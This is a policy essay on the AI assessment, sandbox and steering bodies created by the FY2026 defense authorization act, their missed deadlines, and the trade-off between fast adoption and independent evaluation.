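The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, provides for three bodies that could bring the Pentagon's oversight of AI closer to its pace of adoption. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, section 1533 creates a team to assess AI models and write a department-wide assessment framework, with performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements. Section 1534 creates a task force to build sandboxes, isolated computing environments where staff can experiment with and train AI. Section 1535 creates an AI Futures Steering Committee to shape the department's strategy for advanced AI.

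| Body | Deadline to set it up | Later deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment team | June 2026 | Framework by June 2027, major systems assessed by 2028, team ends by 2030 |
| Sandbox task force | April 2026 | Ends by January 2030 |
| Futures steering committee | April 1, 2026 | Report to Congress by January 31, 2027 |

The dates come from AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* and three entries in AGORA, a database of AI laws: *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534* (2025) and *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025).

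Kane and Chaudhry reported that none of these bodies existed in August, and the department does not appear to have announced any since. If the steering committee still doesn't exist, it has less than two months to form, meet and report to Congress. The delay in creating the assessment team also matters because the team's framework is supposed to define a good evaluation. According to ARI, an advocacy group that supported the provision, the framework has to cover levels of risk for different uses and a process for reviewing and approving those uses.

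Even with all three in place, adoption would not have to wait for oversight. The sandbox is partly a way to move faster. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* lists it under accelerating AI adoption, and ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks AI policy, includes streamlining approvals to operate among the task force's duties. A sandbox is a good place to find out how a model fails, if somebody uses it for that and can delay the model's release. The assessments also come late. If the department had adopted a model within 30 days of its release in January 2026, the model could have been in use for almost two years before the team had to assess it.

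The department could tie adoption to oversight by starting its 30-day clock when the assessment team finishes its evaluation, instead of when the vendor releases the model. A shortage of evaluators would then delay adoption, so leaders who wanted new models quickly would have a reason to hire evaluators. They would also have a reason to press for easier evaluations, so the rule would work only if the evaluators were free to resist.

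That depends on whom they answer to. The department's chief AI officer leads the assessment team and also has to get AI into use. A separate reporting line would let testers take a disagreement to someone with no deadline to meet, or to Congress, though it would duplicate some staff and slow adoption somewhat. But it can't protect an office from the person at the top, as Hegseth's cuts to the weapons testing office showed. A legal minimum staff level would protect the office better, as would a rule that certain systems can't be fielded without the testers' signature.

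Congress hasn't consistently pushed in that direction. While it was considering the same defense bill in 2025, Gledhill warned in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* that the bill would roll back testing requirements and disclosures about what contractors' products really cost.

### Whether these rules slow useful systems

All of these arrangements can delay a system that works. Plumb and Horowitz argue that treating AI as something that needs more research, instead of adopting it at scale, will hold back valuable uses in the military operations centers that monitor their regions and help protect the United States from missile attacks. Because the Pentagon's workforce is shrinking, they say, it could end up with too few people to work as it does now and without the AI tools it needs to work differently.

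The same objection applies to civilian offices. If a tool would correctly approve in a day claims that now take a month, each month of testing makes some people wait longer for money they are owed. A rule that ties adoption to the number of reviewers also restricts adoption most in offices with few staff, which are often the offices that automation would help most.

Kane and Chaudhry reply that operators bypass systems they don't trust, but this helps only where people are free to refuse. Elsewhere, the case for waiting must rest on the harm the errors would do, and for some tools that harm is too small to justify much delay.

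The rules can also cause less delay than they seem to. An agency could start using a tool that drafts letters at once and review only a sample of its output, while a tool that refuses benefits would have to wait for enough reviewers. Much of the wait comes from hiring and training, which an agency can begin before the tool is ready. If the benefits agency recruited its 20 extra reviewers while engineers were still building the next version, claimants might wait no longer than they would without the rule.
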